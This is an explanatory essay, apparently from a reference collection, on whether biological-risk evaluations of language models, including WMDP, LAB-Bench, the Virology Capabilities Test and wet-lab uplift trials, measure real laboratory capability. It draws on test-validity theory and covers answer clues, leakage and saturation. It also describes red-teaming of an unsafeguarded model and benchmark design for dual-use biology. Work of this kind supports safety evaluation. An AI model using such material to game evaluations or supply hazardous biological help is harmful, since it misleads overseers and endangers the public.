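# Do biological-risk tests of language models measure real laboratory capability?

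## Why language models are tested for biological risk

Biological-risk tests of language models are exams, exercises and trials that AI developers, governments and researchers use to judge whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with pathogens. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that learns from a large amount of text, including specialist virology and bacteriology. It can answer questions, write plans and, with other software attached, carry out tasks on a computer. Most people who ask a model why their cell culture died have a good reason, but the same advice could help someone who intends harm. Biologists call such knowledge dual-use.

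### The worry

Biological attacks are rare. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The usual explanation is that few people have both the desire and the ability to carry out such an attack.

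Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, fears that widely available models will remove this protection. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he wrote that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that if many such people have an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them will use it. Early sceptics argued that anyone could already find the same facts with a search engine. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit that builds many of the tests, thinks they underrate the difference between getting the information in one piece and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces oneself. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University argues that people with the skill do not necessarily want to use it. The PhD figures are consistent with this, but they do not measure how many people want to do such harm and lack only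 the skill, which is the group Amodei fears.

A model might also take trained people further than they could get alone. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that users with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask a precise question and judge the answer, and that specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor who has recorded oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, points out in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that a novice who needs a model's help will not know when the advice is bad. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research done with its model Claude, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounts that the users were scientists.

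Researchers start from a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, with what skills and means, and by what steps, because "could a model help?" is too vague a question to test. A result about a lone novice in a rented room may not apply to an organised group with a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, divides the path to an attack into six steps: the first idea, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification of the harm. A single test usually addresses one of these steps. Most existing tests concern the design and production of a pathogen in a laboratory, and Götting told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

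Chan and colleagues trace the question to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which, in less than an hour, chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. A 2023 White House executive order then called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to biological weapons. Official wording has remained conditional since then. When the British government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, it wrote that AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity", as Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reported.

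### From exams to laboratory trials

The tests differ greatly in how much human time they take, and therefore in how much they cost. A computer can mark an exam with almost no human help, while a laboratory trial can occupy more than a hundred people for weeks.

Multiple-choice exams are the cheapest tests to run, because specialists write the questions once and a program then gives them to each new model and marks the answers. One well-known benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model, is LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes one part of it, in which the question writers change or leave out a step in a published laboratory protocol and the model has to choose the correction that would rescue the experiment. Some exams use stricter multiple-response questions, which list several statements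 and count an answer as correct only if the model marks every true statement and no false one.

Open questions require the model to write its own answer instead of choosing from options. OpenAI made such a test by rewriting 108 of FutureHouse's spoiled-protocol questions as short-answer questions, which makes them harder and more realistic, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These tests are expensive partly because free-text answers must be judged and partly because developers need to find people to compare the model with. OpenAI had 19 scientists answer the questions, each with a doctorate and more than a year's experience in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material. The score of such specialists under stated conditions is called an expert baseline.

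In a graded-plan test, the model, or a person working with it, writes out a whole experimental procedure, and specialists mark it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In late 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, first saw models write protocols that its assessors judged accurate, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it has since found such protocols feasible in a wet lab. Grading each plan takes a specialist's time, and checking it in the lab takes much more.

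Agentic computer tasks test what a model can do when it has software tools and can take many steps without a person directing each one. A fair amount of modern biology is done in silico, meaning on a computer with no physical experiment. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) explains why SecureBio built such tasks. SecureBio's troubleshooting questions cover only a single exchange with the model, so it added tests in which an agent writes working scripts and protocols or operates the specialised programs that biologists use to study proteins. These tests can reveal uneven performance that an exam would miss. In one of them, agents handled the protein-design tools well but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a longer workflow, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*. OpenAI has also published results from a simulated laboratory, in which its GPT-6.2 Astra model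 had to plan and run several weeks' work on harmless organisms without further guidance. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for what would count as concerning.

All of these tests can be run without the people who might misuse a model. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the internet alone. Even a high-scoring model adds nothing if a novice could have found the same advice through an ordinary search. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should concentrate on how much a model adds to its user's ability to do harm beyond what existing tools allow. An uplift trial measures this by comparing a group that has access to a model with a control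 group. Such trials are fairly manageable when the tasks are done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use several leading models, while the other had only ordinary web resources. OpenAI had earlier run a trial of its GPT-4 model with 100 participants.

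The most expensive test is an uplift trial in a wet lab, where participants have to carry out the experiment successfully themselves. Until recently, such studies had ten participants or fewer, according to Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their own trial, at the non-profit Active Site, had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. These trials are also slow. In the six months Active Site took to publish, four new leading models with better biological capabilities came out, according to the Hindustan Times. The trials also have to use harmless stand-ins, because making the components of a real weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention.

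Developers supplement these tests with red-teaming, in which specialists question a model freely and try to get dangerous material from it. Sessions differ, so the result is closer to an expert opinion than to a score that can be compared across models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to look for new threats using a version without the usual safeguards. They judged the model weak at combining known biology into anything new, according to the verdict Turner reproduces.

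### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves, usually before a release, and publish the results in documents called model cards or system cards. The Frontier Model Forum's list of public evaluations up to 2024 includes entries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also includes a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model by the British and American government institutes. The British institute's first public overview, from December 2025, drew on two years of such work, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

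Non-profits supply many of the tests. SecureBio writes benchmarks, and says that every leading developer has cited them in its model cards or risk frameworks. It also examines some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. RAND, an American think-tank, has run an exercise on attack planning with and without models. Active Site specialises in laboratory trials. Companies other than the leading developers also take part. Scale AI, for example, worked with SecureBio and university researchers on the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues.

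These groups have some ties to the industry they examine. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum supported SecureBio's main virology benchmark through its work with the AI Safety Fund, and is paying for a large wet-lab study together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. An independent board of biosafety and national-security experts reviews the study's results and decides whether and when to publish them. This is sensible because some findings could be hazardous, but it means outsiders may see only part of the evidence.

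Test results matter in practice because developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, according to wording preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. OpenAI chose to treat its GPT-5 thinking model as High in 2025 (*GPT-5 System Card*) and has done the same with the whole GPT-5.6 family (*GPT-5.6 System Card*). Anthropic and Google also tightened their precautions in 2025. The Hindustan Times reported that all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, and that scores on virology questions had influenced such decisions.

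### Two results that are hard to reconcile

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. The leading model in the original study answered 43.8% of them correctly, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities got 22.1% right, according to Chan and colleagues. By May 2026, later models had scored between 55% and 61%.

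Such scores might suggest that a model would help a novice do well in a laboratory, and the Active Site trial tested this. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their performance on relevant biology benchmarks. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Of the 77 novices with access to the models, 4 completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet alone.

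The trial had only nine successes in all, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the models, but it makes a very large one seem unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that readers of the trial disagreed about what held the novices back. Some blamed missing tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, while others thought the models were not good enough. If the novices lacked skill that comes only with practice, better text advice may change little, but if they were following bad advice, a repeat of the trial with newer models could turn out quite differently.

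## The argument from a test score to a claim about risk

The troubleshooting scores and the Active Site trial seem to conflict only if someone reads the scores as a sign that the model would help an untrained person at the bench. If 43.8% means only that a model picks the right answers to hard questions about failed experiments, it is consistent with a trial in which novices gained nothing. Psychologists have argued for seventy years about when it is justified to read more into a test score, because they also study things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety.

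### What makes a reading of a score valid

The same test can support one inference but not another. As Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a virology exam might be good evidence about which of two models knows more virology, but poor evidence about whether either would help a beginner.

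A construct is the capability that a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the test score. One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples is the "ability to plan experiments". Nobody can measure that ability directly, so the evidence that a test measures it has to be indirect. The investigator works out what else should be true if the test measures the construct, and then checks. In an example Cronbach and Meehl invented, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety rise with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and with how much the student sweats on hearing of a failed exam. Both findings support the test. The scores also have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which counts against the rival idea that the test measures ambition.

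When a prediction fails, they wrote, "any link in the chain may be wrong". The test may not measure the construct, the theory linking the construct to the outcome may be mistaken, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly. Any of these could explain the Active Site result. SecureBio's questions may not measure troubleshooting skill, a model's skill may not transfer to the novice who consults it, or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit.

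Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", and new findings can strengthen or weaken it. A few years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argued that the traditional division of validity into separate types was fragmented, and that a single concept should also cover the social consequences of using scores. These consequences matter in practice to developers, who use biology scores to decide which safeguards a model needs.

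In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposed that people who want to use a test score should write out the whole argument from the answers to the conclusion, including each inference and the assumptions behind it. They should then check whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible.

### How a biology test can fail

A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which measurement specialists call construct underrepresentation. For example, an exam on growing cells might cover the order of the steps but not how to recognise cells in poor condition. Scores can also depend on something other than that ability, which specialists call construct-irrelevant variance. If the correct option in a multiple-choice exam is usually the longest, a model can gain marks without any knowledge of biology. A model can also lose marks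 for a correct answer that isn't in the format the marking program requires.

Cronbach and Meehl report a check for the second fault. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual ability, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. By the same reasoning, if a new model does better than its predecessor on troubleshooting questions but its advice is no more useful in a laboratory, it has improved only at answering questions.

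Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity. To see how they differ, suppose someone writes a test of how well a model advises people on cell culture.

- **Content validity** is about coverage. If most of the questions concern contamination and hardly any concern routine care, coverage is poor, however good each question may be.
- **Ecological validity** is about how closely the test resembles real conditions. An exam question describes the problem in a specialist's words and includes the relevant details. A beginner sees that the liquid looks slightly odd, and may not think to mention it.
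- **Predictive validity** is how well the score forecasts an outcome measured separately, here success at the bench. A researcher could give groups of beginners different models and see whether those with the higher-scoring models kept more cultures alive.
- **Construct validity** is the degree to which all such evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the ability to give good advice on cell culture.

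If troubleshooting scores reliably predicted how novices do in the laboratory, it would matter much less exactly what the questions measure. As Cronbach and Meehl remark, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. To show that troubleshooting scores predict laboratory performance, researchers would need several laboratory trials with models whose scores clearly differ. The Active Site trial compared models from only one period with the internet, so it provides a single data point and cannot show a trend. For now, developers have to rely on an argument about what the scores mean.

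### Validity in AI benchmarks

AI researchers have only recently begun to apply these ideas systematically. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures describe the field as a whole and don't show whether any particular biology test is valid. The review also left out tests that developers release without peer review, and many results on biological risk are released that way.

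Wallach, Desai and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) that researchers tend to go straight from a loose concept to a measuring instrument. They recommend defining the concept precisely before choosing the instrument. A developer who goes directly from "biological risk" to a set of virology questions has not yet said which ability would raise the risk, or in whose hands.

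The evidence needed to support a conclusion from a test score depends on the conclusion. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows this with GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects needs fairly little support, mainly evidence that the questions cover the subjects well and that the result carries over to similar exams. The claim that the model is good at scientific questions in general needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance beyond the exam, and Salaudeen and colleagues found none in the paper that introduced GPQA. The claim that the model can reason is even harder to support, because the exam may partly reward memorised knowledge.

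Their general rule is that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. A claim about what a novice could make in a laboratory goes far beyond an exam score. Such gaps also matter in law because, as they point out, the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

Another check is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic requirements for measuring a construct, in this case a model's capability. Scores on tests of the same capability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should separate that capability from others (discriminant validity). If models' virology scores simply rose with their mathematics scores, the virology test might be measuring general ability. It could still be informative,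 since a model with more general ability may well give better advice, but it would be weaker evidence of laboratory know-how in particular.

### Five premises

Kane's method shows how many assumptions a claim about biological risk rests on. The argument goes from a high score on a biology test, through five premises, to the conclusion that the model has reached a level such as OpenAI's "High", where it could meaningfully help a novice do harm.

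1. **The score reflects biological knowledge, not cues or memorised answers.** A model may have met the questions, or very similar ones, in its training text. Bean and colleagues describe this problem with a popular set of school mathematics problems, where performance dropped significantly on new questions of the same kind.

2. **The test covers what practical work needs.** This is a matter of content and ecological validity. Someone at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, decide what matters and carry out the remedy by hand, and a written question may require none of this.

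3. **Comparisons with experts, and experts' grades, mean what they seem to mean.** A claim that a model beat virologists depends on who they were, how long they had and what they could look up. Grades for a written plan depend on whether a specialist can tell from paper that the plan would work. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the standard of comparison is sometimes no more valid than the test. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because he straightened a desk blotter.

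4. **A person of concern can draw out the help and act on it.** Testers know what to ask, and they put effort into elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that bring out what a model can do. A novice has to find the right questions, recognise a bad answer and turn a good one into physical work.

5. **That help removes what stands between the person and harm.** Good advice changes little if the person could have found it online, or if the real obstacle is a lack of materials, equipment or a means of release.

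The first three premises concern what the score shows about the model, and the last two connect the model to people and events. The argument needs all five, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% sure that all of them hold (0.8 to the fifth power). This calculation is a simplification, because most of the premises can be partly true. A model might help with some practical tasks and not others, or help a biology student but not a beginner.

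If a premise fails, the score is no longer good evidence of risk, but this does not show that the model is harmless. A model could do badly on an unrepresentative exam and still give useful advice. Some experiments do not rely on all of these premises. A laboratory trial with novices directly measures whether people do better with a model, so its result does not depend on interpreting an exam score. However, the people and tasks in the trial may not resemble those in the threat model.

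### The critique by Peppin and colleagues

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that current tests lack theoretical validity and rigour. Its authors concluded that the public evidence mostly did not contain sound threat models and robust ways to test them. One part of their review covers specialised programs for predicting and designing proteins and other biological sequences, which they considered too unreliable and too dependent on expert users to pose much risk yet. The other covers language models that help people find information and plan an attack.

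The evidence cited for language models came from four studies, none of them an exam. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots. No group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. RAND randomly assigned teams, 45 people in all, to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI's trial with 100 participants, half with biology doctorates and half undergraduates, also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not give enough detail to tell whether the difference could be due to chance.

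Most of the criticism targets the fifth premise. Peppin and colleagues argue that information is usually needed early in the path to an attack, and that a person who has it must still obtain materials, make the agent and release it. They knew of no empirical study that connected information from a language model to these later steps. OpenAI itself had acknowledged that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat. Peppin and colleagues also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They challenge the fourth premise with the finding that people with a model planned no better than people with the internet.

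They say much less about the first three premises. They mention help with laboratory troubleshooting as a separate threat model with few empirical studies behind it, and describe SecureBio's virology benchmark as one possible way to investigate it. They also quote Anthropic's caution that results on expert-level evaluations may not carry over directly to real-world capabilities. This doubt is reasonable, but they did not examine any evaluation closely enough to show that it measures the wrong thing.

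Peppin and colleagues made a strong point about the missing connection to later steps. Their conclusion that language models did not "meaningfully increase" the risk is less secure, because a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. RAND scored teams' plans, so it had fewer than 45 independent results to compare. They write in the caption to their table of studies that every comparison with the internet found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance for Claude 3 as unclear. As they point out, three of the four studies also involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific.

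The evidence was also getting old. Peppin and colleagues had already reached the same assessment from the same four studies in a 2024 preprint. The newest model named in these studies, Claude 3, came out in early 2024. By the time the final version appeared in June 2025, OpenAI had reported that its deep research system could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. Peppin and colleagues mention this in the final version but don't change their overall assessment.

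The figure of 30,000 people can support either side because it doesn't show whether the number is limited by knowledge, which a model could supply, or by hand skill and access to materials, which a model could not.

The disagreement raises the question of who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on those who warn of a risk. Cronbach and Meehl likewise thought that anyone who wants to use a test in practice must first show that it works. But the claim that a model poses no immediate risk is also an interpretation of test results, so it needs support too. Some of the critics work for Cohere and Mistral AI, which have an interest in the answer because they develop language models. Still, the critics say that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility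 of harm, and they call for research on the whole path to an attack. SecureBio replies that tests are still the best low-cost evidence available.

The Active Site trial has since supplied some of the evidence they found missing by following novices from information to physical work. Its result supports their doubts more directly than any planning study they had in 2025, although the trial used only a harmless virus and covered only the laboratory stage.

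## Multiple-choice exams of biological knowledge

Developers take many of their biological-risk scores from exams that a computer can mark. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed recent model cards and found that automatically marked closed questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Inferring risk from these scores requires, first, that good results reflect knowledge of biology rather than lucky guesses, clues in the answer options or memorised answers.

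### What the main exams contain

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the exam most closely related to weapons. Its questions each have four options; 1,273 concern biology, and the rest cover chemistry and cybersecurity. The academics and technical consultants who wrote them started from a threat model that ran from the idea for an attack through design, building and testing to release. They then asked what a person would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The full set cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question.

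A public exam on dangerous knowledge would spread some of that knowledge, so the writers removed sensitive material and asked about neighbouring topics. A question might concern published research that someone would have to understand before attempting anything more dangerous. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

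WMDP was designed to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning methods, which remove that knowledge from a trained model. A researcher applies such a method, then checks that the model's WMDP score falls while its score on a general exam stays about the same. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses WMDP in this way. Ho and Berg suspect that so many of the questions read like a science quiz because WMDP was meant for unlearning. Quiz questions suit that purpose because the researcher only wants to know whether the model has lost particular facts.

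The general exam in these unlearning experiments is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. Four are biological: high-school biology, college biology, medical genomics and virology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) used only the high-school and college biology questions to measure harmless biological knowledge, because the other two subjects overlapped too much with WMDP. A general academic exam therefore includes some of the knowledge that is classed as hazardous in WMDP.

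GPQA is harder, with about 105 graduate-level biology questions that a person should not be able to answer just by searching the web, according to *BioTIER* (2026). On GPQA Diamond, a selected part of the exam that also covers physics and chemistry, R&D World reports that specialists averaged 81.3%. Non-specialists using Google scored 22.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. A model that does well on GPQA can therefore supply answers that an untrained person would not readily find with a search engine, which is relevant to uplift. But the questions cover graduate science in general, not work with pathogens.

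LAB-Bench covers research tasks such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure or working with DNA sequences. FutureHouse designed it to show whether a model would make a useful research assistant, and Ho and Berg point out that it was not meant to measure dangerous capabilities. The part nearest to laboratory work is ProtocolQA, the 82 questions about published protocols with a planted error. In an invented example, a recipe for growing yeast omits the sugar. The model is told that the yeast barely multiplied and must choose "add sugar" over several other plausible changes.

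Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make. They also object that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol and avoid the planted error. This seems right about the particular errors in the exam, but people also make mistakes when following a correct protocol, and the ability to reason from a bad result to its cause would be useful then. A more serious problem is that a model may not need this ability to pass. If the original protocol was in its training data, it could spot the altered step from memory. OpenAI's short-answer version of ProtocolQA removes the options but does not prevent this.

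### Scores above the experts

In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the publicly described biology exams. Ho and Berg showed that by June 2025 the best models clearly outscored the experts on most of these exams and were approaching full marks. Their figures came largely from Justen's 2025 study of biology benchmarks and a 2025 RAND report by Dev and colleagues. The RAND team tested leading models on biological and chemical knowledge and, according to *BioTIER*, found substantial expertise that could enable dual-use work.

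Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, from May 2026, gives more recent figures for four models that anyone can download. On the biology part of WMDP, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, gpt-oss-120b 86.3%, Qwen3-Coder 83.2% and Meta's own Code World Model 78.1%, each with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The exam cannot separate the top two, but gpt-oss-120b got 25.0% right and Llama 4 Maverick only 15.9% when they had to find mistakes in laboratory protocols and describe them in their own words. Scores on the exam are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models, which researchers call saturation. The practical maximum is probably somewhat below 100%, because large question sets usually contain some faulty answers.

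These four models all scored below the expert baseline on LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA and DNA sequence questions. They passed it only on literature questions, when they had a tool for searching the relevant papers. These results are consistent with Ho and Berg's because Ho and Berg tracked the best score from any developer, whereas Meta compared models that were not the strongest of their time.

Developers still report results on these exams. xAI's model card for Grok 4.6, from August 2026, has sections on WMDP and on the multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench. A new exam may not stay difficult for models for long. *BioEVAL* (2026) introduced PhD-level questions on bioengineering from institutions around the world, and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model small enough to run on a local device, scored 85% on them in the first published results.

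Models can still be getting better at biology when their average scores on the older exams are flat, because an average can hide the tasks on which they are improving. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for such tasks using item response theory, a method from psychological testing. The research institute Ai2 explains that the method starts from the idea that some questions distinguish strong candidates from weak ones much better than others do. A question that every recent model answers correctly, for example, is useless for comparing them. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks had stopped being informative, but that a set of harder tasks still separated models and accounted for most of the recent gains. They describe these harder tasks as theoretically relevant to real-world risk, but confirming this would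 require laboratory results.

### Guessing, and clues in the options

A model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by choosing at random. Imagine an exam with 300 such questions, on which a model answers 240 correctly and so scores 80%. If it knew 220 of the answers and guessed the other 80, it would get about 20 of the guesses right, which makes 240. It therefore knows about 73% of the answers, not 80%. In general, if *s* is the score and *k* the share of answers known,

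*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

Clues in the options lower the estimate further. Suppose that anyone could solve 100 of the 300 questions from the options alone. The model gets these right whether or not it knows any biology, so only the other 200 are informative. It answered 140 of those correctly, or 70%, which the same correction reduces to 120, or 60%. The formula is also rough because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all four options, when a model that can rule out two of them will guess right half the time.

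The real WMDP resembles this invented case. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). If they had been guessing at random, independently of each other, all three would have been right on about 20. The best of the three, Llama 3.3, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

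A model can pick the correct option without seeing the question, partly because question writers tend to word that option more carefully, which makes it longer and more precise. The model can also use its knowledge of biology. If three options are false statements and the fourth is true, a knowledgeable reader will choose the fourth without seeing the question. The 405 questions may therefore measure knowledge as well as skill at taking exams.

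The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* helps to separate the two. O'Brien and colleagues trained small models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with much of the dual-use biology material filtered out. They then compared the models' scores on the 405 questions and on the rest.

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 solvable from options | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
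| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores by 17 to 24 percentage points on the 405 questions and by only about 9 on the others, so knowledge did help with the questions that looked guessable. Even so, the filtered models, which had little relevant knowledge, answered about half of the 405 correctly, twice the rate expected by chance. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the list of options and had the models rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. WMDP therefore does contain clues to the answers, and a modest score on the test may be very weak evidence of biological knowledge.

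Clues explain much less of the high scores. Even if Llama 4 Maverick got all 405 of the easy questions right because of clues, it must have answered about 80% of the other 868 correctly to score 86.4%. After correcting for guessing, that means it knew roughly 73% of them. The true figure could be lower, since a stronger model may notice clues that the three test models missed. But weak models can gain the most from clues, so the exam probably understates the gap between weak and strong models.

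Familiarity with the multiple-choice format seems to matter less, at least for these small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of them further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice texts, and scores on the 868 questions rose by only about two points. The format can also lower a score. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused to answer 0.6% of the biology questions in WMDP. Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model occasionally gave answers in the wrong form, so Meta had a language model extract the choice before marking.

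Multiple-response questions make guessing much harder. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers, so a random answer is nearly always wrong. In Meta's private exam on practical laboratory knowledge, the four models scored 70% to 77% on 200 single-answer questions and 29% to 42% on 100 multiple-response ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the format may not account for the whole gap. Giving no credit for partly correct answers also hides partial knowledge. A model that marks each statement correctly 85% of the time will get all five right on only 44% of the questions.

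### Leakage into training data

An exam can also lose its value because its answers are public. *Beyond Questions* (2026) explains that researchers normally post the answers online so that others can repeat the test, and developers may then collect those pages along with the rest of the web. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats this as inevitable for any prominent benchmark and cites it as one reason scores on MMLU and several other exams are near their ceiling.

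A model that answers a question about an enzyme using a paper in its training data has the information, and a user could get it by asking. But if the test's answers leaked and the model has only memorised which option goes with which question, its score is not evidence of knowledge, because it will not give the answer when a user words the question differently.

Results from two exams suggest that leakage is not the main source of high scores. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in 2025, before *BioEVAL* appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorised that exam, although the question writers may have reused older material. Meta's exam is private, which makes leakage less likely, and the four models still answered most of its single-answer questions correctly. Models could have gained marks on both exams by guessing or using clues, but the results suggest that the first premise largely holds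 for strong models, in that a good part of the score reflects biological knowledge. It is harder to tell how much leakage has added to scores on WMDP or MMLU, because most developers do not publish their training text.

Question writers could change the questions regularly. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise the reliance on fixed datasets and propose a dynamic benchmark for biological discovery. But models tested in different years would then answer different questions, which makes progress harder to track.

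### The case for keeping the exams

The advantages of multiple-choice exams are mostly practical. The exams are cheap enough to repeat whenever a model changes, and Ho and Berg consider benchmarks the only biological-risk tests whose scores can easily be compared over time and between companies. They also find the results easier to interpret than those of other tests in the model cards, because anyone can read sample questions, whereas companies often leave out the scoring rules for their other tests. If an exam is public, a university or government institute can check a company's score by running the same questions.

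The exams are most convincing as evidence for comparisons between models. Meta used them to argue that releasing Code World Model would add little to the existing risk, since people could already download models that did as well or better. Accepting this argument does not require knowing what 78% on WMDP means for laboratory work, but it does require assuming that clues and leaked answers helped the compared models about equally, which may not be true when the models come from different developers. O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing models that differed mainly in whether they had been trained on the filtered text.

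Models with equal scores may still differ in how well they explain their answers. This matters in the laboratory, where a person whose cells have just died has no list of options to choose from and depends on the explanation. *BioEVAL* also compared the models' explanations with those of experts. Qwen models chose the right option about as often as some of their competitors, but their explanations were less similar to the experts' on average. This is only weak evidence that the explanations were worse, because a sound explanation can use quite different words.

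## Questions about troubleshooting laboratory work

Biology experiments often fail, and much of a laboratory scientist's skill lies in working out why. Exams such as WMDP barely test this skill, so a model could do well on them and still be little use to someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Several newer tests require the model to diagnose failed experiments. The argument's second premise, that the test covers what practical work needs, is most likely to hold for these tests.

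### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best known of these tests, and most of its questions include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the answers draw on know-how that researchers pick up more from lab meetings and hallway conversations than from textbooks.

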